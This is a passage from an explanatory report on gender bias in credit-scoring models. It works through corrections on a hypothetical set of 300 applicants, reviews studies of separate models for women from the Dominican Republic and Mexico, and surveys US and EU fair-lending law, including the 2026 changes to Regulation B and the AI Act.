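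When the prompts did state gender, the top-20 gap grew from 0.0007 to 0.0050, although the top-five gap shrank from 0.0033 to 0.0001. All these differences are based on very few successful recommendations, since a hit rate of 0.0336 in 5,000 test cases means about 168 hits. If women accounted for a quarter of the cases, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of 0.005 or more. The test therefore provides better evidence that the method is fast than that it makes recommendations fairer to women.

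Another approach is to correct for bias while the model is building the list of recommendations. *FAIDER* (2026) does this with gender as the protected trait, but its experiments only cover recommending items from a supplied set, not items the language model proposes.

Ma and colleagues find that studies of language-model recommenders are hard to compare because they define fairness differently and use different prompts and models. Many report only one run, although a language model can give different answers to the same request. Most of the evidence is in English. A change in the recommendations when the user's gender changes isn't necessarily unfair, since it may reflect a real difference in preferences. Most tests score only one set of recommendations, so researchers know little about whether a correction lasts once users respond and the conversation continues.

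## Correcting credit models, and what the law allows

A lender whose model overestimates some women's risk can change the model, the training data, the approval cut-off or the questions on the application form. Each change helps some applicants, but some also cause others to be denied loans. The most direct corrections treat a woman and a man with the same file differently, which US law forbids.

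### Six corrections for the same 300 applicants

Imagine that 150 men and 150 women apply for loans. A third of each group have had the same job for years, a third are self-employed and a third have just started a new job. The lender earns £150 when a borrower repays and loses £850 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a 15% risk and approves anyone below that. Its past borrowers had the same risks as these applicants, but three-quarters of them in each kind of work were men. The estimated risk depends on how the lender builds its model:

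| Applicants | True risk | Gender-blind | Gender as an input | Separate models | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men, same job for years | 6% | 5% | 5.7% | 6% | 4% |
| 50 men, self-employed | 12% | 13% | 13.7% | 12% | 14% |
| 50 men, new job | 18% | 16% | 16.7% | 18% | 14% |
| 50 women, same job for years | 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| 50 women, self-employed | 16% | 13% | 11% | 16% | 14% |
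| 50 women, new job | 10% | 16% | 14% | 10% | 14% |

Using the gender-blind model, the lender approves 100 men and 100 women, and 9 in each group default. These totals look fair, but the lender refuses the women in new jobs, whose true risk is 10%, and loses money on self-employed women, whose true risk is 16%.

In the simplest kind of model, adding gender as an input puts every woman's estimate a fixed amount, here 2.7 points, below that of a man in the same kind of work. Women in new jobs now get loans. But the estimate for self-employed women, which was already too low, also drops, from 13% to 11%.

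A separate cut-off for women leads to the same approvals. The lender keeps the gender-blind estimates but approves women with an estimated risk of up to 17%. Women in new jobs then get loans, but if interest rates depend on estimated risk, they pay the rate for a 16% risk instead of a 10% risk.

Fitting separate models for women and men gets all six estimates right, so women in new jobs gain loans and self-employed women lose them. But each model has fewer records. If the lender had 1,200 past borrowers, only 100 would be self-employed women. Even with a true risk of 16%, there is about a one-in-three chance that fewer than 15 of those 100 would default, and the model would then wrongly approve self-employed women. Caire and Fernandez Vidal cover both methods in their guide for lenders and give AB Bank Zambia and TymeBank in South Africa as examples of using gender as an input.

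Rebalancing gives women's and men's past records equal weight in a gender-blind model. Everyone in a new job now gets a loan, including men with an 18% risk. The lender still profits from this group, because half of these applicants are women and the average risk is 14%. If three-quarters of the applicants were men, the average would be 16% and the lender would lose money on the group. Kelley and colleagues' simulated lenders also lost profit when they rebalanced their data.

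A lender can also look for another gender-blind model that is just as accurate but has a smaller gap. In this example, it could approve people in new jobs and refuse the self-employed, and 18 of the 200 borrowers would still default. Among people who would repay, the share who get loans rises from 67% to 69% for women and falls from 69% to 67% for men, so the gap reverses instead of closing. Real models have many more variables and therefore more alternatives, like the decision trees that Hurlin and colleagues fitted to the German data. But a lender that tested the alternative in this example on its past borrowers, who were mostly men, would probably reject it as less accurate, because 16% of those in new jobs defaulted, compared with 13% of the self-employed.

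The last option is to collect better variables. Suppose the lender asks for rent records, and 45 of the women and 25 of the men in new jobs have paid on time for two years. People with such a record have an 8% risk and the others 28%, whatever their gender. The lender can then approve the 70 people who paid on time without knowing who is a woman. The lender still overlooks the risk of self-employed women.

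| Correction | Who gains a loan | Who loses one | Expected defaults | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gender-blind) | – | – | 18 of 200 | £12,000 |
| Gender as an input | Women in new jobs | Nobody | 23 of 250 | £14,500 |
| 17% cut-off for women | Women in new jobs | Nobody | 23 of 250 | £14,500 |
| Separate models | Women in new jobs | Self-employed women | 15 of 200 | £15,000 |
| Rebalanced data | Women and men in new jobs | Nobody | 32 of 300 | £13,000 |
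| Different gender-blind model | Women and men in new jobs | Self-employed women and men | 18 of 200 | £12,000 |
| Rent records | 45 women and 25 men in new jobs | Nobody | 23.6 of 270 | £16,900 |

In four of these cases, the lender has enough money for everyone it wants to approve, so nobody loses a loan. If the number of loans were fixed, as in the European car-loan comparison, approving another woman would mean rejecting someone else. The profit figures also exclude the cost of collecting and checking rent records.

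*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether other data could predict default among people in Mexico who had no conventional credit score. All of them had a credit card from RappiCard, a joint venture between a bank and the delivery app Rappi. A model that used their app orders, phone and email details, and other data predicted default with an AUC of 0.752. The AUC was 0.044 lower without the phone and email details, and 0.028 lower without the app orders. The model was less accurate for people with two or fewer orders (0.707) than for people with at least 27 (0.777), so a thin record can be a problem with app data too.

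New variables can also act as proxies for gender. In the RappiCard data, 42% of women and 34% of men used an Apple device. More data also doesn't automatically bring in more women. Microfinance Gateway (2026) reports that the benefits of alternative data have been uneven and that women are still underrepresented among borrowers.

### The Dominican study of separate models

MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* describes early results that the economist Sean Higgins presented in November 2019. The data, from a bank in the Dominican Republic, covered about 20,000 low-income people, half of them women. The researchers trained one model on everyone's repayment histories, with gender as an input, and another on the women's histories alone. With the women-only model, 93% of the women got more credit.

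Higgins gave a lower figure, about 80%, in an undated interview, the Financial Alliance for Women's *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*. This was the share of women who scored higher under separate models for women and men than under an equally sophisticated single model that included gender. Higgins called this result preliminary too, because the team was still adding mobile phone data.

Neither figure shows how many more women would get loans. A woman whose estimated risk falls from 30.0% to 29.9% has a better score, but the lender will probably still refuse her. The figures also don't show how much worse the other women's scores become. If both models predict the right number of defaults among women overall, their average estimates for women must be equal. A fall of 1 percentage point for 93% of women would then require an average rise of about 13 percentage points for the remaining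 7%.

The team planned a randomised trial to find out whether the extra loans would help. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model* describes the design:

1. Score each female applicant with both the standard model and the women-only model.
2. Lend to women whom both models approve and refuse women whom both reject.
3. When the models disagree, decide at random whether to lend.
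4. Compare the women's finances, work and well-being six months later.

The third step would also provide repayment records for women whom a standard model rejects, which lenders normally don't have. The sample included 1,928 women who had applied for a digital loan. The team doesn't appear to have published final results. In August 2026, J-PAL still described the study as ongoing, but the research directory EGER lists it as inactive, with dates of 2018 to 2021.

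### What happened in Mexico

The same researchers, Chioda and colleagues, did publish a test of separate models, but with the Mexican RappiCard data. They compared a pooled model that used gender as an input with separate models for women and men. In both cases, they simulated a lender that approves anyone whose predicted default risk is 20% or less.

| Decision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 52.0% | 52.0% |
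| Only the separate model approves | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Only the pooled model approves | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Both refuse | 40.2% | 42.6% |

Separate models would raise women's approval rate from 54.2% to 57.7% and leave men's almost unchanged (54.8% and 54.6%). They would give a card to 12.3% of the women whom the pooled model would refuse and deny one to 4.0% of the women it would approve. The effect is much smaller than a reader might expect from "93% of women", though the two figures measure different things.

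Chioda and colleagues describe the additional women as low-risk borrowers whom the pooled model had missed, but their other results only weakly support this. If separate models captured women's behaviour better, they should rank women's risk more accurately, but the AUC for women fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.740. The default rate among approved people rose from 9.8% to 10.2%. If half the people in the test were women, the extra defaults would equal about 23% of the extra loans, which is above the lender's 20% limit. Rounding makes that figure imprecise, and some people also lost approval, but the figure gives no sign that the new borrowers were unusually safe.

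Everyone in the test had already received a card under RappiCard's earlier rules, so the researchers couldn't check the models on people those rules excluded. They report that the company plans to lend to a random sample of people the new model rejects.

A revised version with the same title, by Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026), is due to appear in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Its abstract still covers the delivery-app data but no longer mentions separate models for women and men, so the 2024 figures are the best available from this team. The Dominican trial, however, was meant to measure what happened to women who actually got the loans, which the 2024 figures do not measure.

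### Why the most direct correction is illegal in the US

Mexico lets lenders use gender in credit scoring. Since 2021, it has also required banks to factor it in when they calculate reserves, the money they set aside for losses. For a woman's personal or car loan, the bank lowers the estimated probability of default by 4%, so a 10% risk becomes 9.6%.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars lenders from considering sex when they assess creditworthiness. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have interpreted this law and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, as banning both disparate treatment (deliberately basing a decision on a characteristic such as sex) and disparate impact (harming a protected group through a neutral rule without sufficient business justification).

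Adding gender as an input, fitting separate models and setting separate cut-offs are disparate treatment, because an applicant's sex can change the decision. A lender can't defend them by showing they make the estimates more accurate. Rebalancing and searching for a fairer gender-blind model don't use the applicant's sex in the decision, but developers still need to know which past borrowers were women.

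In a disparate-impact case, the borrower must identify a specific practice that causes a statistically significant gap. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and courts have accepted only one such purpose, assessing creditworthiness. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected "market forces" as an excuse for racial differences in loan terms. By the same reasoning, a lender couldn't justify charging women more by arguing that they compare fewer offers. Courts have yet to apply these principles to algorithmic pricing.

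Together, the two bans can leave a lender with no easy way to correct its model. If a gender-blind model overestimates women's risk, the resulting prices could have an unlawful disparate impact, but using a gender-aware model, like the one in Coots and colleagues' simulation, would be disparate treatment. The lender could look for permitted variables that explain the difference, though Coots and colleagues say it is unclear what those would be or how easily a lender could collect them.

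The law also makes the problem hard to detect, because outside mortgages auditors usually have to guess applicants' sex from their first names. If wrong guesses shrink a 1-point gap to 0.8 points, as in the earlier example, an auditor needs about 1.6 times as many borrowers to detect it as reliably. A lender with a few thousand customers might have too few for any test. First names also can't reliably identify people who are neither women nor men.

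Small-business loans are becoming an exception. A 2010 law requires lenders to collect data on applications for them, including whether women own the business. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, has set a compliance date of 1 January 2028.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

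The bureau issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises three changes:

- Regulation B no longer contains an "effects test", and it states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability.
- The ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate, and no longer covers those that merely create a negative impression.
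- Lenders can't use sex, race, colour or national origin to define who qualifies for a special purpose credit program, a scheme for groups that have had trouble getting credit.

The restrictions cover special programs that for-profit lenders offer or take part in (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Such programs had been one of the few ways lenders could openly consider sex. For example, a bank could create a loan program for women starting businesses.

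Under the bureau's reading, ECOA now forbids lenders from using gender to correct a model's overestimate, but allows the overestimate itself if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. Lenders also have less legal reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued in federal court to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd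 Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act or state laws on disparate impact, and a lender that deliberately uses a proxy for sex still commits disparate treatment, according to Financial Services Perspectives. A woman who suspects her mortgage was priced unfairly can therefore still bring a federal disparate-impact claim, and mortgage lenders record the data she would need. For a credit card or personal loan, she may have to rely on state law, and nobody will have recorded her sex.

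### The rules in the European Union

EU Directive 2004/113/EC bans direct and indirect sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, including loans. A lender discriminates directly if it refuses a man a loan that it would give a woman with the same file. A neutral scoring rule that puts women at a disadvantage can be indirect discrimination unless the lender can justify it.

Accurate statistics are not always a defence. The directive originally let countries allow insurers to charge women and men different prices where data showed a real difference in risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in 2011, with effect from December 2012. A European lender therefore faces a conflict similar to the one in the US, but EU law still covers unintended harm.

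The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use "high-risk" systems. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those for detecting fraud. Developers of such systems will have to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. They will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't ready.

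Even then, the duties may not apply to some credit models. A system already on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, which could discourage a lender from redesigning an old model to reduce a gender gap. Simple models may also fall outside the Act. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that some readings of the legal definition of AI could exclude systems based on logistic regression. The ban on sex discrimination still applies, whatever method a lender uses.

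The 2026 amendment also added Article 4a, which lets developers of high-risk systems process "special categories" of personal data when this is "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that use the systems, such as banks, can also do this under narrower conditions, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The National Law Review lists ethnic origin, political opinions and health among the special categories of data. Sex is not one of them, so a European lender can record it for an audit under ordinary data-protection rules, without the new exception in Article 4a. The exception matters more for a lender that wants to know, for example, whether its model disadvantages women from an ethnic minority. It permits the use of sensitive data to check and correct a model, but doesn't override the ban on deciding an applicant's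 case by sex.

### How prepared are companies in five EU countries?

FRA commissioned interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden to find out how companies and public bodies assess high-risk AI. The 38 interviews were with developers, users and experts, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. They took place between summer 2024 and early 2025.

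None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. FRA found that they mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, though some also looked for bias. People who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it counted as high-risk. This matters because the Act sometimes lets developers decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk.

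The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, but not credit. Banks already have specialised supervisors and long experience of testing models, so they may be better prepared. But a bank can test a model thoroughly for accuracy and still miss a gender gap, as the car-loan study showed. The interviews also took place before the duties applied, when many interviewees were waiting for official guidance, so they are better evidence of how much companies still had to learn than of how well the law will work.

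### Should a lender know who is a woman?

One argument for gender-blind rules is that people should be judged by what they have done, not by their sex. In the example of 300 applicants, 41 of the 50 men in new jobs would repay, but with separate models the lender refuses them all while approving women with identical files. A man can stay longer in his job, but he can't change how other men repay their loans. Separate models can hurt women in the same way. Of the 50 self-employed women, 42 would repay, but the lender refuses them all because other self-employed women defaulted.

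Supporters of calibration reply that a gender-blind model also judges people by group averages, but the group is mostly male. A woman in a new job gets an estimated default risk of 16% because most past borrowers in new jobs were men, who defaulted more often. In the interview with the Financial Alliance for Women, Higgins compares this to predicting deaths among 20-year-olds. Young men die more often than young women, so a prediction that ignores gender is too high for women and too low for men.

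This reply shows that gender-blind estimates can be wrong, but it doesn't settle whether sex is an acceptable basis for a decision. Lenders have a history of requiring women to have a male co-signer, and someone could accept a small loss of accuracy to keep lenders from setting terms by sex again. EU law already bars insurers from doing so.

Calibration also doesn't always favour women. In the German loan data, women defaulted more often than men, so a gender-aware model might well raise women's estimated risk. Anyone who wants such models because they are more accurate has to accept that result too. Allowing lenders to use gender only when it helps women would need a different justification, such as making up for past exclusion.

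Misuse is a more practical worry. Andrew Selbst, a law professor quoted by MIT Technology Review, warns that changing the law would let bad actors add gender and race to their models and discriminate in ways that are very hard to police. A regulator can easily check whether a model uses gender, but not whether the weight on it reflects a real difference in risk. To justify charging men more, a lender could cite records like those in the earlier example, where biased loan officers made men look twice as risky as women. Selbst also worries about harm to transgender and nonbinary people, whom separate models for women and men don't account for.

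Higgins favours changing the law, but with safeguards. He argues that if banks can't use data on gender and race even to test their models, biases come to light only when people complain publicly, as in the Apple Card case.

The case for recording sex to test a model is stronger than the case for using it in decisions. If women in new jobs default 10% of the time when the model predicts 16%, testing would reveal the gap, and the lender could then look for data, such as rent records, that explains it. The lender would have to keep the data on sex away from the people and software that make decisions. US mortgage lenders in effect already have to do this, since they record sex but can't base decisions on it.

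If no permitted variable explains the difference, a gender-blind rule leaves some error that disadvantages women. The cost to borrowers may be modest. On the US platform that Coots and colleagues audited, it was roughly $140 over three years for the average woman, but that figure covers only women who got loans. A woman whom a lender refuses because of the same error loses both the loan and the chance to build a credit record with it.
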